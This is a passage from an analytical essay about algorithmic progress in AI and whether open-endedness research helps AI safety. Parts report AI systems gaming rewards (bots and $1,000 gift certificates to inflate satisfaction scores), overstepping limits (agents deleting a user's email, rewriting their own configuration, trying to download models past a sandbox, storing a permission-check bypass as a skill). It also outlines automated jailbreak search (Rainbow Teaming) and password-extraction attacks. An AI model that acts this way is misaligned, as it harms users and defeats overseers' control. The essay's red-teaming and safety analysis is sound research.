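Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researcher decides which model gets which method. Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and swapped its components one at a time for alternatives, mostly older ones. They adjusted the learning rate for each version and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same loss.

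| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Simpler form of normalization (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

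No single change reaches a factor of 2, and together they gain less than the table suggests. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to imitate an early transformer, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, not the 3.55 predicted from the separate results. The shortfall mentioned earlier, from 21.7 to 7.9, arose in the same way, in a comparison that started further back, with the LSTM, the leading design before the transformer.

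They compare this to putting the engine of a Model T into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it. The measured loss then includes the effect of the mismatch as well. For the four reverted components, the gains credited to each one separately add up, in logarithms, to more than four times their combined gain. The exact figure is uncertain, since individual training runs put the combined gain at 2.7 instead of 1.33. But anyone who measures a component's contribution by removing it from a finished system, including an archive from a code evolution system, faces the same problem.

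Algorithmic changes therefore produced little gain at this small scale. Adding generous estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts (a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network) brings the total to about 76-fold. The estimate of 22,000-fold is 290 times larger.

### Two changes that grow with scale

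Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by scale-dependent innovations. They trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, and found that the avoidable part of the loss falls as a power of compute. The exponent is 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for the early-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Since the two transformers have nearly the same exponent, the changes made after 2017 save about the same fraction of compute at any size. The LSTM's exponent is quite different. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer:

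$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{transformer}}}\ \propto\ C_{\text{transformer}}^{\,0.093/0.067-1}\approx C_{\text{transformer}}^{\,0.39}.$$

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. On the fitted curves, the advantage is 7.9 at a modest level of performance, 29 at a better one, and 77 at the compute levels of 2017.

The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. An influential 2020 paper recommended spending most of any increase in compute on model size. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and the dataset only 1.9 times larger. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that the two should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction by assuming that developers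 had been following the 2020 advice, but for many of the models nobody knows whether they were.

Extended to the compute levels of 2023, the pieces add up as follows.

| Change | Gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. "Everything else" is mostly mixture-of-experts, for which Gundlach and colleagues took a gain of 2 from other studies. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. They suggest that better data, smaller innovations they didn't test, or errors in their exponents could make up the difference. (An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, so other figures are in circulation.)

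Experiments that took three days on eight graphics chips are a small basis for such a large estimate. Ho, discussing an earlier version, objected to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The total would fall to 485 if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller than measured, and rise to 35,860 if it were 25% larger. The LSTM may also look worse than it should, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. The division of credit is more robust than the total, since the two large changes accounted for a majority of the gains in all of these checks.

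The estimated share that depends on scale may be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts gives a flat 2-fold advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which that advantage keeps growing with compute, with estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold.

None of the changes in this accounting came from open-endedness research. But the concentration of credit is a weaker argument against small fields than it seems. If most ideas contribute almost nothing and one contributes a factor of 352, a field's value depends mainly on its chance of producing a rare large one, which is hard to judge from its average paper.

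### Measured against what?

Scale-dependent innovations also make it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. Suppose a developer trains a new mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using the same method but more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the advantage over LSTMs widens with scale. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer doesn't grow at all, because that advantage is a constant factor of 2.

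Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this kind. In this account, the field switched to transformers once and then scaled them up, and their growing advantage appeared in the statistics as a steady flow of new ideas. This would also explain why Ho and colleagues give the transformer a fifth of the credit while Gundlach and colleagues give it nearly three quarters. Ho and colleagues' model treats the transformer's advantage as an almost constant multiplier and attributes the later growth to a time trend.

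The choice of reference matters just as much for open-endedness. Code evolution looks very effective compared with random mutation of programs, but less so compared with best-of-N sampling from the same language model. Estimating a method's counterfactual contribution requires comparing it with what developers would have used instead, at the scale they would have used it.

### Separating an idea from the scale it needs

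One reply to the compute-centred view is that it credits compute with gains that also needed the idea. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, contrast two simple models of capability $K$, with $A$ for the quality of algorithms and $T$ for training compute. The conventional model is $K=A\cdot T$. Their alternative, a deliberately extreme case, is

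$$K=\min(A,T)\cdot T,$$

in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them.

Suppose $A$ and $T$ both rise from 1 to 10, which raises capability from 1 to 100 in either model. In the conventional model, algorithms and compute each contribute a factor of 10 in either order, so each gets half the credit. In the alternative model, better algorithms contribute nothing if they come first and a factor of 10 if they come second. Averaging the logarithms of the contributions over the two orders gives compute 75% of the credit and algorithms 25%. An observer who saw only the start and the end couldn't tell which division was right.

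Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods that work well at large scale because compute was growing and large-scale results were rewarded. If compute had stayed scarce, researchers would have had reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. The gains of under 100 at small scale therefore measure how today's methods perform there, not what researchers would have achieved if compute had never grown.

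Forethought's argument gives the ideas less credit. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might now beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one, so somebody would surely notice. The more an idea's advantage grows with scale, the harder it is to miss, and the less its discovery would have been delayed without its original inventors. Removing the transformer could therefore eliminate most of the efficiency gain, even if its original discovery brought that gain forward by only a modest amount of time.

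This makes it harder to credit open-endedness research with gains at the frontier. If archive searches become more valuable as models and budgets grow, developers would probably have found them anyway, and if the searches don't become more valuable, their contribution at the frontier may be small. A line of research gets the most counterfactual credit for ideas that are valuable at the frontier but whose value is hard to see in advance.

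### What separates the best models from the rest

The strongest evidence for compute at the frontier comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Their regression explains the score $y_i$ of model $i$, expressed as log-odds, by four things:

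$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}=\beta_0+\beta_c\log c_i+\delta_t+\nu_j+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $c_i$ is training compute. The term $\delta_t$ is the same for all models released in period $t$, so it captures progress that the whole field shares. The term $\nu_j$ is the same for all models from developer $j$, so it captures any lasting advantage that developer has, its "secret sauce". The remainder, $\varepsilon_i$, is specific to the individual model.

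Mertens and colleagues report two results about compute that are easy to confuse. In their Shapley decomposition of the differences among all 809 models, compute accounts for only 32%. Companies account for about 14%, shared progress for less than that, and nearly half is specific to individual models. The 80–90% figure applies only to the best models. To calculate it, they took the top scorers of the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and divided each score among the terms of the regression. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

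Between those two models, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute grew about 5,000-fold and contributed 2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress contributed 0.7, equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, and company advantages contributed 0.3. The model-specific term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict.

Below the frontier, by contrast, the compute that major developers needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, with company methods and shared progress contributing about equally. Companies also differ by up to a factor of 61 in how efficiently they use compute. Good ideas can therefore improve small models considerably, though that is different from advancing frontier capability.

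The compute figures for large proprietary models are outside estimates, since the companies don't publish them. The main pattern held without those models. Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute used in that process. When they included these models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

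The larger difficulty is that a regression can credit a technique only if some models use it and others don't. Nearly all current language models are transformers, so the transformer explains almost none of the variation in this dataset, although by Gundlach and colleagues' accounting it is the most important idea of the period. The regression also wouldn't detect the effect of open-endedness research if it had helped every developer equally from the start, and if the research had spread during those years, its effect couldn't be separated from everything else in the shared term.

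The compute term has the same limitation. How much an extra unit of compute raises the score depends on how well developers know how to use it, and without the transformer it would have raised the score by less. Mertens and colleagues' result gives good reason to think that a developer without access to compute will fall behind, but we can't use it to work out how good GPT-4.5 would have been without some of the ideas behind it.

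### How much comes from data

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models using combinations of recipe and dataset, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Comparing losses would have been meaningless because loss depends on the text a model has learned to predict.

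At the largest compute budget tested, six years of improvements produced a 12.0-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better model recipes. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain. The 2019 dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, dataset builders were scraping the whole internet and training classifiers to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

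The two kinds of gain look independent in one respect, since simply adding a data effect and a model effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. In terms of compute, however, they overlap a good deal. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but the joint improvement Patel and Han measured, 1.57-fold a year, compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same shortfall among components of the transformer.

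Patel and Han themselves doubt that the result applies to frontier models. Small models have little capacity and need carefully chosen text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think that measuring compute efficiency undervalues work on models, because much of that work made more compute usable by keeping larger training runs from breaking down. A study like Mertens's would count this benefit as a gain from compute.

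### Where open-endedness would show up

Byrnes's classification helps to show what all these studies leave out. He says he wrote it quickly and isn't an expert, so the numbers are best read as informed guesses. He sorts algorithmic progress into five kinds:

- Improvements to the core learning algorithm. Apart from the transformer itself, he guesses that these have been worth at most about 10-fold since 2018.
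- Innovations that let models handle much longer texts. He considers them very important but can't put a number on them.
- Optimizations for particular hardware and training set-ups. These take constant work but always have a ceiling, since a chip can't be more than fully used.
- Better data, including text written by paid experts and text generated by stronger models.
- Changes that efficiency doesn't capture, such as training on human feedback, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and tools.

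As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold saving. He suggests the saving could break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimizations and 8-fold from data.

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments mainly cover the first kind of progress, such as changes to activation functions and position encodings, where open-endedness research has little to offer. Its supporters expect it to help by generating training tasks (which belongs with data or reinforcement learning), searching for better programs, and making training infrastructure more efficient. Its near absence from the experiments' results is therefore unsurprising.

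Gains from infrastructure work are particularly easy to attribute to the wrong source. Byrnes describes a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring usage back up to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, while an outsider sees constant efficiency and more compute. If a system like AlphaEvolve finds a way to train faster on the same chips, a study based on the number of operations performed will likewise show more compute and no new idea.

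Reinforcement learning is the largest omission from Gundlach and colleagues' study. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved capabilities about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which exceeds the gain from all the small transformer changes combined. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. Patel and Han say that so many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning that the pace of pretraining is no longer the most important question.

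This weakens the claim that pretraining studies settle who deserves credit, but it does not show that open-endedness deserves it. Reinforcement learning has its own long history, and training a model on a fixed set of mathematics problems uses nothing from POET. Supporters of open-endedness would need to show that developers generate or select training tasks by methods that came from that field, and that models trained without those methods would be noticeably worse.

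The compute-centred view may also extend to reinforcement learning. Training can reinforce successful attempts only if the model sometimes solves the problem, and Forethought points to evidence that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. If so, the value of generated tasks would depend on the size of the model attempting them. No study has yet measured how the gain from reinforcement learning varies with compute, and Forethought thinks the experiment would be hard to design because this training comes last, after many other choices about data and method.

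## The case that open-endedness research serves safety, and the case against

Supporters of open-endedness research also say that it helps make AI safe. Clune makes the case most directly, in his essay on why he works on self-improving AI despite risks that have kept him awake many nights. He has a stake in the argument because he co-founded a company to build the technology. He gives three reasons: the benefits of superintelligence outweigh its risks; humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best he can do is help make it safe; and open-ended methods can find and fix dangerous flaws in AI systems.

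### What the reasons depend on

Clune thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance and teach everyone almost for free. These benefits justify the work only if they are likely and valuable enough to outweigh a possible catastrophe, and he gives no figures for the benefits or the risk. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that anyone can make the comparison yet. At a safety event in October 2026, his working group tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. Suggestions ranged from reducing software vulnerabilities to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the list was so varied because people were imagining quite different outcomes.

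The appeal to benefits also fits poorly with the claim of inevitability. If humanity will build this technology whatever Clune does, it will get the benefits without his help. His work can then affect only when the technology arrives and how safe it is. If the technology arrives sooner, so do the benefits, but there is less time for safety research.

The technology's inevitability alone doesn't justify helping to build it, since people worried about safety could work on safety without building anything. Clune's choice to help build it makes sense if doing so lets him improve safety more than it speeds up the danger. Whether the technology is inevitable depends partly on how often other researchers arrived at the field's ideas independently.

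The claim about open-ended methods is the easiest to check, because Clune names three examples: Rainbow Teaming, Automated Capability Discovery and Foundation Model Self-Play. He co-wrote the last two, and Tim Rocktäschel, another co-founder of his company, co-wrote the first.

### Rainbow Teaming

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but some wordings still get harmful answers. Red teaming means looking for such failures on purpose. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) turned this search into a MAP-Elites problem, in which each part corresponds to a part of the earlier robot example.

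| Designing fast robots | Finding a model's failures |
|---|---|
| A robot design | A prompt |
| Height and weight | Category of harm and style of attack |
| Speed | How unsafe the tested model's response is |
| A random change to the design | A language model rewrites the prompt |
| The faster robot keeps the cell | A second language model compares the two responses, and the prompt with the less safe response keeps the cell |

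The archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten categories of harm and ten styles of attack. Unlike ordinary MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming picks the cell first, favouring those where the current prompt works badly, and then has the language model write a prompt for it. A filter throws out about 24% of the rewritten prompts for being too similar to their parents. Without the filter, the share of successful prompts rose from 92% to 99%, but the archive became much more repetitive, which makes it less useful to a developer who wants to know all the ways a model can fail.

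After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive succeeded against two small Llama models from Meta, and 98% against two other open models. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times to get 1,500 prompts, then trained one of the Llama models on 1,200 of them paired with safe refusals. On the 300 prompts kept for testing, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3% as judged by GPT-4, and from 95% to 0.7% as judged by Llama Guard, a safety classifier.

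The model lost little ability, with its score falling from 22.4% to 21.9% on a mathematics test and from 41.2% to 40.5% on a broad knowledge test. But when Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. That figure is the better measure of the retrained model's safety because the repeated search could adapt to the new model, as a real attacker would, whereas the 300 test prompts came from searches against the old one. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of search and training to lower the success rate.

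They compared the search with two weaker versions of itself. One ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch. The other rewrote prompts only within their own cells, so a success in one category could not help in another. The full search found more failures than either. In a separate test on trivia questions, it filled 97% of the cells, while the version that wrote prompts from scratch filled 90%.

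They also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, a 2023 method in which a language model keeps revising an attack on one chosen target. On a standard set of 100 harmful behaviours, Llama Guard counted successes on 41 behaviours for Rainbow Teaming and 11 for a version of PAIR using the same language model. The test set's own classifier was much stricter and counted 7 for Rainbow Teaming, 1 for that version of PAIR and 4 for the original. So the archive helped find failures. But the training experiment compared the model only with the same model before training, so it doesn't show whether failures found by a simpler method would have made the model just as safe. Meta has since used Rainbow Teaming on its own models.

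### Automated Capability Discovery

Developers have to think of a failure before they can test a model for it. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, tried to automate that step. One language model, the "scientist", sees a sample of tasks from an archive and writes a new kind of task, with code to score it. If the task is too similar to old ones, the scientist discards it. Otherwise a second model, the "subject", attempts the task several times, and the task and the result go into the archive.

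GPT-4o both proposed the tasks and attempted them. Over 5,000 rounds, it produced 1,330 new tasks at a cost of about ten cents each. It solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. About a fifth of its proposals were still new at the end, so it had not run out of new tasks to propose.

Lu and colleagues checked the results against human judgement. People considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also mostly agreed with the automatic scores (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.86 out of 1), though the automatic judge was slightly too generous and agreed with people less on the hardest tasks. But the main experiments didn't compare the method with another search, so we don't know how many of the 1,330 tasks a model would have produced if simply asked for unusual test questions. Lu and colleagues recommend using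 the method to supplement existing safety tests, not replace them. They also suggest that models could train on the tasks it generates, which would make it a source of capability too.

### Foundation Model Self-Play

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, ran a comparison much closer to the one needed here. In their safety experiment, a language model guards a password behind one of seven increasingly strict defences, and another writes small programs that try to extract it. They tested four ways of producing these attackers. One used a quality-diversity archive, one searched only for novelty, one kept improving a single attacker, and a baseline rewrote attackers without feedback on their performance.

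All four beat the first two defences every time, and none beat the seventh. The table gives their median success rates on the other four defences.

| Method | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity archive | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 83% |
| Novelty only | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% | 70% |
| Improving one attacker | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 71% |
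| No feedback | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

Most of the gain came from feedback. Improving one attacker without an archive raised the average from 8% to 71%, and adding the quality-diversity archive raised it another 12 percentage points.

Dharna and colleagues then had the models write new defences and tested them against 18 of the strongest attackers. Within ten rounds, none of those attackers could get the password, and the baseline without feedback patched the holes as well. In this game, open-ended search helped with finding attacks but wasn't needed to write defences against them. Defenders still benefit from the search because they have to find a hole before they can patch it. But the 18 attackers could not adapt to the new defences, so this result has the same weakness as the 0.3% figure for Rainbow Teaming.

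Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use such a search to find vulnerabilities without disclosing them. Rainbow Teaming raises the same problem. On average, about half of the prompts it found for one model also worked on others, and up to 66% worked on GPT-4o.

### Creativity and control

The case against began within the field. Clune co-wrote *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) with Joel Lehman, one of the inventors of novelty search. The paper asks whether anyone can steer an open-ended search towards safe results without destroying the creativity that makes it useful.

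Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what a designer wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents try to do. In ordinary machine learning, the reward usually translates the goal directly, so someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something good. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, not intelligence, and still produced human minds. Humans then developed aims of their own, and now use birth control to avoid the reproduction that evolution rewarded. Like the regulator of an economy, the designer of an open-ended system can set the rules but not choose the products.

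The same indirectness might be valuable. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that much of what people value, such as justice and art, exists because humans stopped serving evolution's "goal" single-mindedly. They suggest that designers may even want agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them, whereas much safety research tries to keep an AI's aims as specified.

Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether open-ended processes can be controlled. People bred friendly dogs from wolves, and other breeders tamed foxes in 30 generations. But the cane toads that Australia imported to control a pest failed to do so and devastated local wildlife. The researchers make few confident recommendations. One test they propose is whether an algorithm can fill the wanted cells of a MAP-Elites archive without ever producing a strong solution in a forbidden one. Rainbow Teaming can't pass this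 test even in principle, because it works by filling an archive with successful attacks.

Richard Socher, chief executive of the company Clune co-founded, is more confident. *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying the company has enough control because "we define the rewards, we define the environments". Yet he also described an AI tasked with raising a customer satisfaction score. The quickest way was to have a million bots call the hotline and leave top ratings. Told to use only real customers, the AI gave each caller a $1,000 gift certificate. People had defined the reward in both cases. Socher answers that companies will switch off an AI that behaves like this, but Lichtenberg notes that this assumes they can.

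### Systems that keep changing

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) formalize the worry in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, using Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. Because its novelty condition requires ever more surprising artifacts, Sheth and colleagues conclude that open-endedness is unpredictable by definition, so nobody can know in advance that all future results will be safe.

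This argument rules out approving a system once and then leaving it alone. It applies less to a system under constant supervision, because the learnability condition guarantees that an observer's forecasts will improve with continued watching. Surprising results can also be harmless, as AlphaGo's unexpected moves were.

Sheth and colleagues' second concern is that alignment, the fit between a system's behaviour and human values, can drift. Let $M_t$ be what the observer knows at time $t$, $A_{t'}$ a later artifact, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ a measure of how badly an artifact fits human values, and $\epsilon$ the most misfit anyone would accept. A safety certificate issued at time $t$ fails if

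$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(M_t,A_{t'})]\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(M_t,A_{t^*})]>\epsilon.$$

In words, the next artifacts look acceptable but a later one does not. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't follow from novelty and learnability. It could happen, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

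Poor traceability makes such failures harder to investigate. In a long open-ended run, a small early change can alter the course of everything that follows. Investigators normally look for a cause by changing one thing and comparing the new run with the original, but here the two runs may soon have little in common.

Sheth and colleagues cite two incidents involving OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, as evidence. When one copy compressed its memory, it lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting its user's email. Another reportedly added new instructions to its own configuration file, and its user noticed only two weeks later. Sheth and colleagues describe these incidents as precursors. Both are real failures of long-running agents, but neither agent was running an open-ended search.

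Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* how an archive could make self-improving AI less safe. Suppose a coding agent finds a shortcut that bypasses a permission check. The harm ends there if the agent forgets the shortcut, but if it stores the shortcut as a reusable skill because the task scored well, later versions inherit it. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is still thin. Gong and colleagues caution that many of the studies cited as evidence that AI goals shift, such as those on models that behave differently under observation, don't by themselves show drift from one update to the next.

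### Did the safety tools need this field?

Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods can make models more robust, and they recommend these methods for red teaming. They disagree with Clune about how strongly this supports the view that open-endedness research serves safety. That depends partly on what safety researchers would have used instead.

Red teamers had alternatives to quality-diversity search, such as PAIR, which came before Rainbow Teaming. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists two other methods that reward varied attacks without such a search, one by adding a novelty objective and one by rewarding differences from past attempts. But variety does seem to need deliberate effort. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), reinforcement learning made a model better at attacking but did not automatically make its attacks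 more diverse. An extra reward for diversity helped in some runs and made others collapse. An archive may therefore be a more dependable way to get variety, and open-endedness research deserves some credit for it.

Clune's belief that self-improving AI is inevitable reduces that credit. If others would have built it without him, perhaps others would also have built tools for finding its flaws. He could reply that companies have stronger reasons to pursue capability than safety, so the safety tools were less certain to be built without him. That is reasonable in general, but red teaming is a weak example because companies lose money when their products fail in public.

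### Can the tools keep pace?

Clune expects to develop more such tools as AI becomes more powerful. But in all three of his examples, the models being examined stayed fixed during the search and answered in text, while Sheth and colleagues worry about systems that change as they run. They want red teaming to cover the whole process, including how earlier results shape later ones, and none of Clune's examples does that.

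Stronger models will improve the tools, but they will also improve attackers' tools and produce behaviour that is harder to judge. The automatic judge in Automated Capability Discovery was already least reliable on the hardest tasks. In Foundation Model Self-Play, some of the generated attackers tried to download other AI models to help them, which the task had not called for, and the sandbox blocked them. This small incident is more encouraging because the precaution worked against unexpected behaviour, although the attackers had little power to begin with.

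Conitzer doubts that people can hand alignment over to AI. If AI does all the later alignment research, building that first AI researcher is the last alignment work humans do, and any mistake in it may go uncorrected. He would rather have such a system than nothing but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". To weigh tools like Clune's against the hazards, we would need to measure both on a common scale, but these experiments measure only the tools.

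### Would abstaining change anything?

Conitzer treats the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game between two parties. A simple version with invented numbers shows why people disagree about that decision. A developer gains 3 by starting, and if both developers start, each suffers an expected harm of 4. In one case, each start contributes 2 to that harm. In the other, a single start causes the full harm of 4, perhaps because both systems would have the same flaw. The table shows one developer's expected payoff.

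| | The other abstains | The other starts |
|---|---|---|
| Harms add up: abstain | 0 | −2 |
| Harms add up: start | 1 | −1 |
| One start brings all the harm: abstain | 0 | −4 |
| One start brings all the harm: start | −1 | −1 |

If the harms from two developers add together, each does better by starting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so without an enforceable agreement both will start, much as Clune expects. But a developer who abstains anyway halves the harm.

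If one developer starting is enough to cause all the harm, the other prevents none of it by abstaining. Each developer does best by doing what the other does, so both will abstain if each trusts the other to. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. A belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling in this situation, because developers start only when they expect others to.

Real developers would have to trust more than one rival. Besides the large laboratories, Conitzer names four startups pursuing self-improvement, including Clune's. Voluntary restraint also has a poor record. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) notes that the institute's 2023 call for a pause went unheeded. It also reports that Anthropic has urged companies to consider slowing down or pausing, so at least one leading developer still regards the question as open.

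Socher, whose own company is behind in the race, objects that a pause for everyone would mainly help whoever is ahead. That may be true, but it is no reason to think that a slower race would be just as dangerous.

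## What citations show, and whether the ideas would have been found anyway

Without open-endedness research, the people who built AlphaEvolve would have lacked whatever ideas they took from it, though they might have found replacements. Citations are the usual evidence of what they took. Evidence about whether they would have found replacements comes mainly from cases in which separate groups had the same idea at about the same time.

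### Ways to trace an idea

The simplest method is to count how often later papers cite a work, but many citations hardly matter. *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations* (Moravcsik and Murugesan, 1975) examined 30 physics papers and judged about two fifths of their references perfunctory, meaning that the citing paper didn't depend on them. *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015) labelled 465 citations in computational linguistics by purpose and found that the later paper used or extended the earlier one in only about 15% of them.

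Main path analysis, which Hummon and Doreian introduced in 1989 with a study of DNA research, looks at whole chains of citations. In a common version, the weight of a link from an older work $u$ to a newer work $v$ is the number of complete chains that run through it:

$$w(u,v)=N_{\text{in}}(u)\times N_{\text{out}}(v).$$

$N_{\text{in}}(u)$ is the number of ways to reach $u$ from the oldest works in the network, and $N_{\text{out}}(v)$ is the number of ways to reach the newest works from $v$. The main path is the chain of links with the largest total weight.

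A much simplified ancestry of AlphaEvolve has six works, including AlphaEvolve itself. *Evolution through Large Models* draws on genetic programming (the evolution of computer programs, a field that took shape around 1990) and on MAP-Elites. FunSearch draws on *Evolution through Large Models* and island models. AlphaEvolve draws on the other five.

| Link | $N_{\text{in}}$ | $N_{\text{out}}$ | Weight |
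|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming → Evolution through Large Models | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| MAP-Elites → Evolution through Large Models | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Island models → FunSearch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Evolution through Large Models → FunSearch | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Evolution through Large Models → AlphaEvolve | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| FunSearch → AlphaEvolve | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Each of the three oldest works → AlphaEvolve | 1 | 1 | 1 |

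Two chains tie for the heaviest, with a total weight of 7. One starts from genetic programming and the other from MAP-Elites, and both run through *Evolution through Large Models* and FunSearch to AlphaEvolve. If we add a textbook that cites the original work on genetic programming and is cited by both *Evolution through Large Models* and AlphaEvolve, the chain through the textbook weighs 12 and the one from MAP-Elites only 9. Genetic programming then becomes the sole ancestor on the main path, even though the textbook contains no new idea. The method therefore favors an old field with many intermediate publications over a young one.

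Patent citations can help trace research into industry. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017), in *The Dual Frontier*, connected 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles. About 61% of the patents linked back to an article, directly or through other patents, and 80% of the articles with at least one citation linked forward to a patent. This method works well for drugs but less well for AI training methods, which companies often keep secret instead of patenting.

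People also spread ideas when they change jobs. The National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) treats people and publications together as the carriers of basic knowledge. A researcher can bring a method to a new employer that never cites it, so historians also compare author lists and careers.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s, two US government agencies traced important innovations to the research behind them and reached nearly opposite conclusions about basic science.

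The Department of Defense began Project Hindsight to find out whether its research spending had improved its weapons. According to the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. They compared each system with an older one that did roughly the same job and listed the advances that only the newer one used. Then they traced each advance back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it, and documented 710 of them. They looked only at work done after the Second World War and spent about three months on each system.

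Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 summary in *Science*, reported that newer systems performed better than older ones because of many innovations working together, only 10% of which had existed when engineers designed the older system. It classified 91% of its 710 events as technology and 9% as science. A recognized defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the events, and only 0.3%, or about two, came from undirected science.

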